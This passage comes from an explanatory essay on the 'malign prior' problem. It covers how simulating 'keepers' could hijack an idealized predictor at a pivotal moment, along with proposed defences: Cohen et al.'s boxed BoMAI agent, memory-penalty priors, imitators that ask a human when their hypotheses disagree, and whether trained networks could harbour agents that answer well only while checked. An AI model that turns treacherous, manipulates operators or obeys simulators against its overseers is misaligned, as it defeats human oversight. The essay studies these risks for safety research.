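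The theory also restricts what an agent can value. The agent can never be certain that a program is not running, because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more programs. Since it plans for the worst case, it can't usefully prefer that something not run. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It implies that adding a person in torment can't make a world worse, and that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. Most people would disagree. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange.

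She and Appel make the agent's values concern computations, such as the programs that simulate a world with paperclips in it, because letting it care directly about physical objects would bring the original problem back. An agent that valued physical paperclips would need a rule for finding them among quantum fields, and keepers could arrange for their universe to have a much shorter rule.

The theory also has a gap when applied to a system that only predicts. Kosoy told Christiano that the theory has no "subjective expectations per se", only a formula for comparing policies. If the universe runs the predictor's code on both the true continuation and the keepers', then both occur under the hypothesis, which doesn't give the odds of seeing one or the other. The people outside the sealed room wanted those odds, and to get them they would have to give the predictor a goal, such as scoring well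 in the real world, and define that goal in terms of computations.

A commenter on Xu's post raised a more practical objection, that programmers won't have such fine control over what a learning system believes. The commenter doubted that the human genome builds in one kind of bridge rule rather than another, and thought that any such rules people have emerge from learning algorithms, experience and reward. Kosoy answered that programmers write specific code, which works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so they do control the hypothesis space. The code does determine what a system can learn, but somebody can write it without knowing which hypotheses it favors, and Kosoy and Appel's remedy requires that knowledge.

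The commenter preferred to train a system to be averse to rethinking its whole picture of the world because of such arguments, and to stop and ask when it was conflicted. Kosoy thought this would be hard to calibrate. A system that stops at every small conflict will never do anything, but a Cartesian system that ignores small conflicts will go along with the keepers, because it assigns their hypothesis a so much higher probability than the ordinary one that there is hardly any conflict.

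### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a different account of self-knowledge. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. The ideal predictor has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains other predictors like itself. The paper avoids this problem by using imaginary devices called reflective oracles, which allow the agents' hypotheses to include the true universe even if it contains other agents of the same kind. When the hypotheses do include it, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and the agents can predict each other consistently.

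This looks like the better treatment of embedded predictors that Wentworth hoped would eliminate the problem with keepers. It removes a real defect, but the prior still favors short descriptions. A faithful simulation reproduces the agent's actions along with its observations, so predicting both doesn't help the agent tell the simulation from the real world. Even if its predictions converge in the long run, they can be wrong at one well-chosen moment. Christiano had already told Wentworth that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle seemed to leave the same problem.

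### Weighting by importance

Under the proposals so far, the keepers still have the advantage of imitating only predictors that matter. Taylor considers giving the ordinary hypothesis the same advantage. Decisions made on a natural Earth may affect a large part of the universe, while decisions made in a zoo can affect only what its keepers allow. An importance-weighted predictor would therefore weight each machine it might be in proportion to how much depends on that machine's forecasts.

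Suppose there are a thousand zoos for one natural Earth, and decisions made on the natural Earth affect a billion times as much as decisions made in any one zoo. If the predictor's designers give every machine the same weight, the odds are a thousand to one that the predictor is in a zoo. If they weight by importance instead, the thousand zoos together get a millionth of the natural Earth's weight, so the odds are a million to one that the predictor is on the natural Earth.

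But the designers have to define importance, and they might use a measure that rates regions of space by size and temperature. The keepers own many regions that score well but are useless to everyone, perhaps because their dust is poisonous, so they lose nothing by giving each zoo's inhabitants control of one. If each of these regions rates a tenth as high as everything the natural Earth can affect, the thousand zoos have a combined weight of 100, and the predictor again expects the keepers' data, now at odds of 100 to 1.

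With a thousand zoos, the natural Earth stays ahead only if the measure gives each zoo's region less than a thousandth of the natural Earth's share. With a million zoos, the limit is a millionth. An error that would be harmless in most calculations can decide the result here, because the keepers look for the places where the measure is most wrong and put their zoos there.

Taylor compares this to trading with aliens before knowing which parts of space one values. The designers would have to get the measure right before the predictor had learned anything about the universe. This seems pretty hard to Taylor, who was pessimistic about solving it and reports that Christiano was too.

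A commenter replied that nobody needs to write the measure by hand, because an agent that has the right goals and chooses actions for their consequences will act as though it were on the natural Earth whenever much more depends on its actions there. Matolcsi later made a similar recommendation, arguing that the Oracle's users should have asked about expected value.

But the agent still has to be given the right goals, and the commenter saw that the keepers could interfere there too. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a person's goals from their behavior. If the agent uses a malign predictor to model that person, the keepers can supply false behavior and so give it false goals. Christiano made the same point to Kosoy. He thought an agent with a fixed utility function might well be safe, because keepers would dominate its expectations about its own experiences but not about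 the things it values. If it has to learn that function from its experiences, for example by observing a human, it seems vulnerable again.

The commenter proposed a partial solution that relies on the hypotheses disagreeing only at certain times. The agent could learn what the person is trying to achieve within the periods when the hypotheses agree, and give little value to anything that happens when they disagree. It would then learn intermediate goals, such as keeping the laboratory running until the end of the month, but not the person's final aims. Another participant thought this was a decent approach if people are content with intermediate goals and use them to build something better.

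### Choosing the universal machine at random

Keepers save 20 to 30 bits by ignoring predictors whose universal machine gives the keepers' universe little weight. Xu suggests hiding the choice of machine from them. The predictor's designers could make the choice depend on very precise historical data, which keepers could learn only from a computationally demanding simulation of that history. Keepers who can't tell which machine a predictor uses have to spread their effort over all of them. Xu hopes that no civilization would then have enough of an advantage to bother with any particular decision.

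Randomizing would not be enough by itself on the earlier figures, which put the keepers 40 to 60 bits ahead. If they can no longer save the 20 to 30 bits for the choice of machine, they still have the 50 bits for importance, minus the 20 to 30 needed to describe their own universe. That leaves them 20 to 30 bits ahead, a factor of at least a million. Randomizing also does nothing against keepers whose universe has a short description in nearly every reasonable language.

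Xu says the proposal assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe, and that keepers in different universes cannot coordinate. If they could coordinate, each group could promise to serve the others' interests whenever the chosen machine happened to favor it. To imitate the predictor, keepers need its exact sensor record, and a simulation accurate enough to produce that record may also produce the secret historical data. The designers should therefore take this data from something that leaves no trace in the record and that the keepers could not easily compute along with it.

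Choosing the machine too freely is also dangerous, because a machine drawn from all possible machines might be one of Neth's gruesome ones, on which absurd hypotheses are short. The designers would need a large collection of machines that all predict sensibly, and nobody has said how to assemble one. *Legitimate Deliberation* (Demski, 2025) mentions the malign prior as evidence that the choice of universal machine can be important, and doubts that any simple theory of good reasoning will settle it. That is a reason to choose the machine carefully, which is hard to do while keeping the choice unpredictable.

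### Refusing to reward simulation

The last proposal keeps the prior but changes how the system uses it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that the system adopt a policy of refusing to do what simulators want, so that they have no motive to simulate it. The commenter concluded that the problem may lie less in the prior than in bad decision theory.

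The last of Christiano's premises is that keepers interfere when a pivotal prediction comes. This approach targets their motive for doing so. It resembles refusing to pay ransoms, which works best if kidnappers know about the refusal in advance. Kosoy likewise writes in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform* that people who study what simulators might want would need to commit beforehand not to give in to blackmail.

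The commenter tried to make the idea more precise by defining a simulator as malign, relative to some agent, if the agent's observations are more likely to come from that simulator than from the real world. That probability depends on whether the simulator expects to gain anything, which depends on how the agent would respond. If the agent's reasoning ignores the simulator, the simulator gains nothing, so the commenter put the probability that it runs the simulation at zero.

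The main objection, mentioned earlier in connection with Wyeth's change of mind, is that the system has to use its prior to recognize the situation. The critic who raised it asked the commenter to set simulators aside and imagine a system whose world model suddenly predicts that most of its available actions will be disastrous. Nothing marks the prediction as a threat, and a system that ignored all such predictions would also ignore real dangers.

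The objection is weaker if the system can at least identify the kind of hypothesis involved, because a hypothesis that explicitly contains simulators is easier to refuse than an unexplained forecast of disaster. But even then, refusing protects the system only from simulators who correctly predict that it will refuse. Those who expect it to give in still have a motive to simulate it, and the weight of their programs doesn't depend on what it later decides.

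Another commenter described the attack as a bad trade. Suppose a sensible prior would give even odds that a system is in a simulation, but the system's actual prior puts the odds at a million to one in favor. The simulation's keepers offer the system a reward in return for control of its universe. The system should accept if the reward is worth more than a millionth of what it gives up, because it thinks it almost certainly doesn't control a real universe. With the sensible prior, it would have refused any reward worth less than the universe.

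Wyeth replied that an agent using causal decision theory, which considers only what its actions cause, would not trade with universes it doesn't believe it is in. The commenter pointed out that keepers can still get what they want from such an agent by simulating it. If the agent thinks that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it will conclude that obeying would probably cause a reward, so causal decision theory recommends obeying. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Such an agent could see its refusal as evidence that all its copies refuse, but it could equally see its obedience as evidence that its simulated copies will get their rewards. Neither way of deciding protects an agent that is badly wrong about how likely it is to be in a simulation.

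A pure predictor can't resist its simulators by refusing to obey them, because they want to influence the forecast itself. The equivalent of refusal would be to forecast on the assumption that nobody is simulating it. Kosoy suggests that knowing which simulators are likely to exist might help people build an "atheist prior", which excludes simulation hypotheses, but she warns that this might be very difficult in practice. Somebody would have to recognize those hypotheses among programs that contain only physics and a starting state.

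Demski's proposal in *Legitimate Deliberation* at least adds human judgment to the AI's own. The AI would predict what its users will eventually conclude, much as the people outside the sealed room want to know today what the person will write in a year. It would trust those conclusions only as far as it expects people to reach them by legitimate means, so it would disregard any that came from manipulation. It would still have to judge what is legitimate, and a malign prior could corrupt that judgment too. But people would help to teach it the standard and correct it over time. Demski hopes that a roughly right standard would lead to better ones, although he has not shown that it would.

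## Memory penalties and asking a human: methods with proofs

Michael Cohen and his co-authors have proved theorems about the safety of two designs. One is an agent that works in a sealed room and prefers world-models that need little memory. The other imitates a person and asks that person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, start with a problem that affects any capable agent that maximizes reward. Such an agent might do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and getting rid of anyone who could interfere. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI, removes the incentive with a physical arrangement. (Its sealed room is not the one in the earlier example. It contains the computer itself, along with a human operator.) An episode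 goes like this:

1. The operator starts the episode and the door locks.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for all the remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens.
4. The operator leaves. Nothing that happens outside can now change the rewards for that episode.

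BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode, so a plan to take over the world would bring reward too late to count. If an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI talks the operator into leaving after step 40 to carry out some scheme, it loses up to 60 points of reward and gets nothing in return.

This works only if the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, separated by near-vacuums, in which the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. They also consider whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

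BoMAI learns about its environment by Bayesian updating, and in each episode it plans with the single most probable world-model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and mentor-led episodes become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

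### A prior that penalizes memory

Under this arrangement, BoMAI gains nothing by influencing the outside world, but it also has to believe this. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the record equally well. But an agent that plans with the memory-cell model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two models, just as an uneventful record doesn't distinguish the keepers' hypothesis from the ordinary one.

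Cohen and colleagues therefore need a prior that favours the typed-reward model. Each of their world-models is a Turing machine that reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. For its calculations it has a short work tape of $\ell$ cells and another of unlimited length. It alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, the machine can read actions and write rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. Any new calculation has to fit in the $\ell$ cells.
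- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape for as long as it likes, but it cannot write any output.

A model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 1/1,024, each extra cell has the same effect as 10 extra bits of program. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also counts the machine's internal states, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell.

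This prior favours models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Outside events cannot affect the room until the door opens, so an efficient model can wait to compute them until the gap between episodes, when the prior doesn't penalise memory use. A model in which current rewards depend on outside events has to compute those events during the episode, which takes more memory.

### What counts as a benign world-model

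The two papers define "benign" in terms of features. A feature is any number between 0 and 1 that someone could in principle read off the state of the real world, such as the reward the operator types. A world-model *models* a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's real values. The world-model is benign if it models some feature that BoMAI's actions in the current episode cannot affect through the outside world.

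The typed reward meets this condition because BoMAI can influence it during the episode only through the operator in the room, but the memory cell doesn't, because BoMAI could influence it through somebody outside. A model whose rewards don't match anything recognizable in the real world isn't benign either.

Cohen and colleagues' definition doesn't refer to agents, unlike the earlier definition of a benign predictor. The memory-cell model fails their test even if it contains no keepers. A model full of keepers passes if its rewards match the typed ones for every sequence of actions, which seems harmless because BoMAI would then earn as much typed reward as it would with an honest model.

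A benign world-model also doesn't make BoMAI truthful, because BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a failure that people can correct by trying again. For example, if operators discover that an earlier proposal was faulty, they can ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument that its new proposal will fail.

One commenter on an early draft described a world-model that comes close to what keepers would do. It gives the true reward for every action the human mentor might take. From the other actions, it selects one for its consequences, gives the true reward for that one, and predicts zero for the rest. BoMAI then takes the selected action whenever its reward is higher than that of the mentor's best action. Cohen replied that if the model selects the action for its effects on the outside world, then its predicted rewards depend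 on outside events, so it isn't benign and the paper's main assumption should exclude it. Cohen added that if the model selects the action for some other reason, it isn't steering the outside world.

### The assumption and the theorem

That main assumption is now the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen and colleagues assume that if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, every world-model that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ but not benign uses more memory during episodes than the true model does. A model is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if, given the actions BoMAI really takes, the probability it assigns to any event in the entire future differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$.

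From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem. Write $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the world-model that BoMAI uses in episode $i$. Then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\,\exists i_0 \;\forall i > i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\,\right] = 1$$

In words, if the memory penalty is severe enough, there is almost certainly some episode after which BoMAI plans only with benign models. The proof has three parts:

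1. The most probable model eventually becomes accurate to within $\varepsilon$ and stays that way. Hutter proved this in 2009 for any learner of this kind that gives the truth some weight.
2. If $\beta$ is small, all the models that need more memory than the true one have very little weight between them, so they are unlikely to include the most probable model infinitely often.
3. Suppose a non-benign model is the most probable one in some late episode. It must be accurate, by the first part, so by the assumption it needs more memory than the true model. But the second part says that such models have stopped coming out on top.

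The second part allows a rough estimate of how severe the penalty has to be. Suppose the true model needs $s$ cells and has a weight of $2^{-300}$ before the memory penalty, like the ordinary hypothesis in the earlier example. With the penalty, its weight is $2^{-300}\beta^{s}$. All the models that need more cells have a combined weight of at most $\beta^{s+1}/(1-\beta)$. The proof limits the chance of failure to the ratio between them,

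$$\frac{\beta^{s+1}/(1-\beta)}{2^{-300}\,\beta^{s}} \approx 2^{300}\,\beta$$

To bring this below one in a thousand, $\beta$ has to be about $2^{-310}$. Each extra cell of memory then lowers a model's prior as much as 310 extra bits of length would, and the whole true model is shorter than that. An agent with this prior would learn extremely slowly. If some crude model uses a million fewer cells than the true one, the true model may start 310 million bits behind, and the agent needs that much evidence before it switches to the true model.

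### What happens before "eventually"

The theorem doesn't give a date for the last non-benign episode, and nobody could tell at the time that it was the last. Christiano pointed out that the theorem is consistent with aliens causing trouble any finite number of times, and keepers may need to succeed only once.

Christiano also thought that safety in the limit is easier to achieve than it sounds if we assume that nothing irreversible happens along the way, because an agent could reach it by trial and error. Cohen replied that the theorem proves more than this, because BoMAI's predictions become benign even for actions it never tries. This is an advantage over Leike and Hutter's AIXI, which could obey an empty threat forever because it never tried disobeying. BoMAI's memory penalty at least counts against some false beliefs of that kind.

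For the early period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They argue that BoMAI should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They add that if a design almost certainly becomes unambitious, everything about it probably pushes it in that direction from the start. Wei Dai objected that this would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI in the meantime. Cohen agreed, but didn't expect them to have control.

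A smaller $\beta$ also makes BoMAI less useful for longer. Wei Dai raised this problem with the earlier design, which penalized running time, and asked whether any setting would make BoMAI both safe and clever enough to explain how to build an AI that is safe without a box. It is sensible to start with a severe penalty and relax it, but the operators wouldn't know how far they could relax it safely, and they couldn't safely find out by experiment.

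Cohen suggested keeping a safe penalty and excluding models that do less than a minimum amount of computation. The minimum would rise slightly each episode until BoMAI reached human level. This works only if a malign model always takes longer than the corresponding benign one by at least some fixed factor, so that the operators can stop in the gap between the two.

### The evidence for the assumption

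Cohen and colleagues tested whether modelling a larger environment takes more memory, which is a much simpler claim than the one they assume. In September 2019 they looked at the public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each of ten environments, they took the neural-network agents that scored above the median and found the one with the least memory, measured by the width of its largest hidden layer. They measured the size of an environment by how many numbers describe its state.

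Memory generally rose with the size of the state. Environments with two to four numbers in their state needed widths of 8 to 24, and the two with 24 numbers needed 400 and 1,600. But the pendulum, with three numbers, needed a width of only 8, while a car on a hill, with two, needed 20. Difficulty matters as well, because the two largest environments are an easier and a harder version of the same walking task, and the harder one needed four times the width.

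This is weak support, and Cohen and colleagues present it mainly to show that the assumption is testable. Several of the agents used methods such as deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions without predicting the environment. A layer's width also reflects what a programmer happened to choose. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such data.

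A commenter objected that BoMAI has to predict the operator's reactions, and that imagining what the operator will do after leaving the room might be a good way to understand the operator's mind. The honest model would then simulate the outside world too, and the non-benign model would need nothing extra. Cohen answered that this causes trouble only if every part of the outside simulation is useful for predicting the room, because a model that leaves out any useless part is more efficient. The commenter agreed that a simulation with no useless parts was unlikely, but could still imagine strange worlds in which it occurred.

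### Whether a treacherous model must be slower or longer

The earlier design penalized time. Cohen argued that a program that later turns on its users must be both longer and slower than one that only predicts. Suppose keepers have found a good method for predicting the operator. They have to run that method and also decide when to stop, so their program takes longer than the method alone.

Like Christiano, Wei Dai thought that a reasoner who works out a method might take far fewer bits to write down than the method itself. For example, suppose a robot stranded on an empty planet has to reach another star. A complete set of instructions would have to include every invention it needs. A program for a general intelligence that wants to get there could be much shorter, because the intelligence would make the inventions itself. If the time penalty is mild, a small delay while it works them out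 wouldn't cancel that saving.

Cohen thought the delay would be larger than this. A reasoner that invents a new method has to run it on a kind of virtual machine, which takes several steps to carry out each step of the method. He was 97% confident that the virtual machine would at least double the running time, and 75% confident that having life evolve first would cause an "egregious slowdown".

Christiano wasn't convinced, because in many programming languages a program can write new code and run it at full speed. A single bug in the simulated physics could give the inhabitants that ability. Wei Dai observed that some languages don't allow this, and Cohen's world-models are fixed Turing machines, which cannot rewrite themselves. Christiano agreed that choosing such a system would be fine if it helped with safety.

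Wei Dai then suggested that the reasoner could have its most-used routines built in, and could also keep improving its method until it overtook any fixed one. Cohen replied that the possibilities range from a very short program, in which life evolves and does everything slowly, to a program with every routine built in. The latter is just a good predictor with an added instruction to turn treacherous, so it is longer than the predictor alone. He thought neither extreme was dangerous and asked for a specific example in between.

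Nobody produced one, but that is not very reassuring, because a reasoner in the middle of the range could be shorter than the fast honest program and faster than the short honest one. Wei Dai concluded that informal reasoning like this couldn't settle the question and that somebody needed to do the math.

Penalizing memory instead changes the problem but doesn't solve it. Keepers can now evolve, study the operator and make their plans between episodes, when the prior penalizes nothing. They can also decide then whether the next episode is important, so their model may need no more memory cells than a benign one until an important episode arrives. The first part of the proof still excludes them in the long run, because a model that will mispredict the results of BoMAI's own actions cannot remain accurate forever, but it doesn't protect the first important episode.

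### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

A system could instead avoid relying on any single hypothesis. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a type of learning called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. For each question, the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", in which case somebody shows it the right answer. With high probability, all its answers must be accurate, and it may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

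Suppose there are $N$ hypotheses, each of which gives a definite answer to every question, and one of them is true. The simplest KWIK method answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks. It never makes an error, and each reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most $N-1$ times. A learner that never asked, but followed the majority and always saw the right answer afterwards, would make at most $\log_2 N$ errors. With 1,024 hypotheses, the first method would ask up to 1,023 questions, and the second would make up to 10 errors. Since keepers need only one error, avoiding errors may justify the questions, but a list of every program up to 300 bits long could require far too many questions.

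People don't always act the same way in the same situation, so one observation of a person rarely eliminates a hypothesis outright. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda deal with this case. Their imitator assigns weights to many models of a human demonstrator, and updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

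1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose a system imitates an adviser who recommends plan A or plan B each day. It has three models of the adviser, and the ordinary one is true. The model with keepers makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until an important day.

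| Model | Weight | A, normal day | B, normal day | A, important day | B, important day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rough guess | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the imitator keeps all three models. On a normal day the lowest probabilities add up to 0.9, so it asks the adviser 10% of the time. On the important day they add up to 0.01, so it asks 99% of the time, and it never recommends B unless the adviser does. A system that averaged the three models by weight would have recommended B with a probability of 61%. When the adviser answers A, the keepers' share falls from 60% to less than 2%, before anyone has acted on a bad recommendation.

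When $\alpha$ is 0.4, the imitator drops the ordinary model, because its weight of 0.30 is less than 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36. It also drops the rough guess. Only the keepers' model is left, so there can be no disagreement between models and the imitator never asks the human. On the important day, it recommends B with a probability of 99%.

### What the bounds guarantee

The method is safe as long as it keeps the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it keeps the true model forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is that model's prior weight. If $\alpha$ is a thousandth of $w$, the probability is at least 99.9%.

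They also limit the questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \;\leq\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. As long as the true model is among the kept ones, the imitator's own choices also converge to the demonstrator's.

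It is easy to see why rare questions keep the imitator safe. If the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because it uses the lowest figure. Asking adds at most $\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's own probability. The total is therefore at most $1 + \theta_t$ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge, and over a whole run the probability of any outcome rises by a factor of at most

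$$\prod_t (1+\theta_t) \;\leq\; e^{\sum_t \theta_t}$$

This assumes that the world reacts the same way whoever chose the action. If the probabilities of asking add up to 10, a disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs happens at most about once in 45,000 runs with the imitator. The imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

The published theorem about unlikely events is much weaker, because it relies on the bound on cubes instead of a known number of questions. With two actions, $w$ at 1/9, $\alpha$ at 1/900 and a run of 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability below roughly $10^{-300{,}000}$.

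The method does far better than its bounds in a small simulation in the same paper. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three clients, who leave if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the demonstrator, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps involve a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations. For these settings, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, far above the largest possible sum, which is the number of steps.

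The simulation contains no model that imitates the true one for a long time and then departs from it. The imitator also starts with a set of models that includes one that is exactly right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is unrealistic for a human demonstrator, and that they have no general way to estimate $w$, which the designers need in order to choose $\alpha$.

### Kosoy's objection to the threshold

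Kosoy objects that there may be no threshold that works if the prior is malign. A strict threshold includes very improbable hypotheses, so the system asks the human constantly. A loose one excludes them, but it may also exclude the true hypothesis if a malign one outweighs it by many bits.

Suppose we add an instruction to the leading hypothesis to predict the opposite at step $n$. If the instruction takes 10 bits and the number takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, then when $n$ is a billion, the altered hypothesis is about 40 bits longer than the original. It has fitted the data equally well so far. Another hypothesis of about the same length predicts the opposite at step $n+1$ instead.

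Suppose the keepers are 50 bits ahead of the truth. To keep the true hypothesis with 99.9% confidence, the designers must set $\alpha$ to about $2^{-60}$. An altered hypothesis then stays under consideration until its step number takes 50 bits to write down, so the system asks a human at almost every step for the first $2^{50}$ steps. At one step a second, that would take about 36 million years. With $\alpha$ at $2^{-20}$, the constant questions end after about a thousand steps, but the system has dropped the true hypothesis and follows the keepers without asking.

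The outcome is much better if the keepers' lead is small. With a lead of 5 bits, as in the example where hypotheses could refer to the predictor's own code using few bits, $\alpha$ can be about $2^{-15}$, and the constant questions stop after 32 steps. With a lead of 30 bits, roughly the limit that Christiano suggested for methods of this kind, they last about a billion steps. This is why Kosoy and Appel want to change the prior first and then use agreement among hypotheses.

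Asking many questions at the start doesn't reduce the keepers' lead. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the demonstrator make every choice for an initial period, so that the true model already has a large weight when the imitator takes over. This works well against models that make early errors. They note that it works badly if many models agree with the true one almost everywhere and each departs from it at a different step, because each answer then eliminates only one model. Keepers who wait for an important day cause the same problem.

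The person also has to be able to answer when asked. The travel agent can choose a restaurant on request, but the people outside the original sealed room wanted to know today what someone would conclude after a year of thought. If the hypotheses disagree about that conclusion, asking the person means waiting a year.

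## Whether the argument carries over to trained neural networks

Most predictors in use are neural networks, and nobody builds a working predictor by listing programs and weighting them by length. A neural network computes an output from an input through layers of simple units. Numbers called parameters determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them gradually to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

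The worry about keepers could carry over to a trained neural network in two ways. Training might select a network that contains an agent with its own aims, much as the universal prior might favor a program that contains keepers. Or a capable network without such an agent might infer, like Matolcsi's Oracle, that its surroundings are artificial. So far only arguments support the first possibility, but researchers have measured how some networks behave when they treat their surroundings as simulated.

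### A better reasoner inside the network

In 2020 Christiano argued that fitting a neural network involves an implicit prior. Many parameter settings fit the same examples equally well but give different outputs on new ones, and training tends to reach some of these settings more than others. The network is therefore biased toward certain ways of generalizing before it has seen any data, and people would not endorse all of them.

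A poor prior can still contain a good belief, either directly, in a program that describes the world and predicts from that description, or indirectly, in a program that describes a better prior and predicts with that. The shortest programs in Xu's dialect of Python mostly work indirectly, by passing their work to ordinary Python. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu adds that if the dialect had a security feature that ordinary Python lacked, these programs would lose that protection.

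Suppose a record takes 10,000 bits to describe under the original prior and 6,000 under a better one. If describing a reasoner who can work out the better prior takes 1,500 bits, the indirect description totals 7,500 bits, which is 2,500 fewer than the direct one. The reasoner could find the better prior just by thinking, for example by using a form of the anthropic update that keeps only the hypotheses that explain why it exists and in which its choices matter.

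Christiano expects something similar if people train a network to answer informal questions in ordinary language. The parameters could encode either how people use words or an agent that reasons about how people use words, and he thinks training is very likely to find the agent. An agent with almost any aim has a reason to answer well while people can check the answers, and may do something else when they can't. Such an agent could steer the outputs without any simulation or distant universe.

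He prefers to solve the problem by giving the original system a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do predictably better. He thought the problem was a huge obstacle in theory but was unsure how serious it would be in practice.

The comparison with the universal prior is fairly loose. A network does limited computation for each output. One with a trillion parameters might perform a few trillion operations per word, while Lloyd's estimate for the history of our universe is up to $10^{120}$ operations, so life will not evolve inside a network. Training would have to put an agent into the parameters. That agent could only come to suspect it had keepers through abstract reasoning, like the reasoner that made Taylor doubt the speed prior.

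Training also doesn't compare every possible network. It starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps, so it might never reach a compact agent, because a partly formed agent may predict no better than no agent at all. But the total-loss bound doesn't carry over either, because its proof requires a mixture in which every hypothesis keeps its proper share of the weight, and ordinary training produces a single network.

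### Networks that reuse their parameters

Taylor remarks in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that convolutional networks share the universal prior's problem if they are large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. A convolutional network applies the same small set of parameters, or weights, at every position on a grid, so it can, for example, detect an edge anywhere in a photograph. This reuse is called weight sharing.

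The Game of Life suits this design very well, because a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. Give the cell 2 points for each neighbour that is on, and 1 point if it is on itself. It will be on at the next tick exactly when the total is 5, 6 or 7. A simple network can apply this rule with 45 parameters. How many it needs for a whole simulation depends on how much it can share. For a grid of a thousand cells by a thousand, the numbers are:

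| Where the network reuses its parameters | One tick | A million ticks |
|---|---|---|
| At every cell and every tick | 45 | 45 |
| At every cell, but not at every tick | 45 | 45 million |
| Nowhere | 45 million | 45 trillion |

Taylor reports Christiano's view that networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Each computing step in such a network needs its own parameters, which training must set correctly. A simulation long enough for keepers to evolve would need an enormous number of parameters. Taylor compares this to a severe penalty on computation, which is appealing for the same reason as Christiano's suggestion about the smallest circuit. Taylor also proposes studying whether a similar argument could cover networks that share weights.

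That extension matters because current language models share weights extensively. Most are transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text, though usually different ones in each layer. When a model writes out its reasoning, it also feeds each new word back in and runs the whole network again, so ten thousand words of reasoning use the same weights at least ten thousand times. That is far too little computation to simulate a universe, but it may be plenty for reasoning about who is supplying the input.

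Taylor and Christiano argue for these points but do not test them on a trained network. To run such a test, researchers would have to recognize an agent inside a network, and it is difficult to define the kind of agent they are looking for. Christiano raised the same difficulty for circuits.

### What a prompt tells a predictor

Even without a hidden agent, a network could come to assign high probability to the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy intended the story of the Holy One to apply to any powerful Cartesian reasoner that prefers simple explanations, and a language model might be one.

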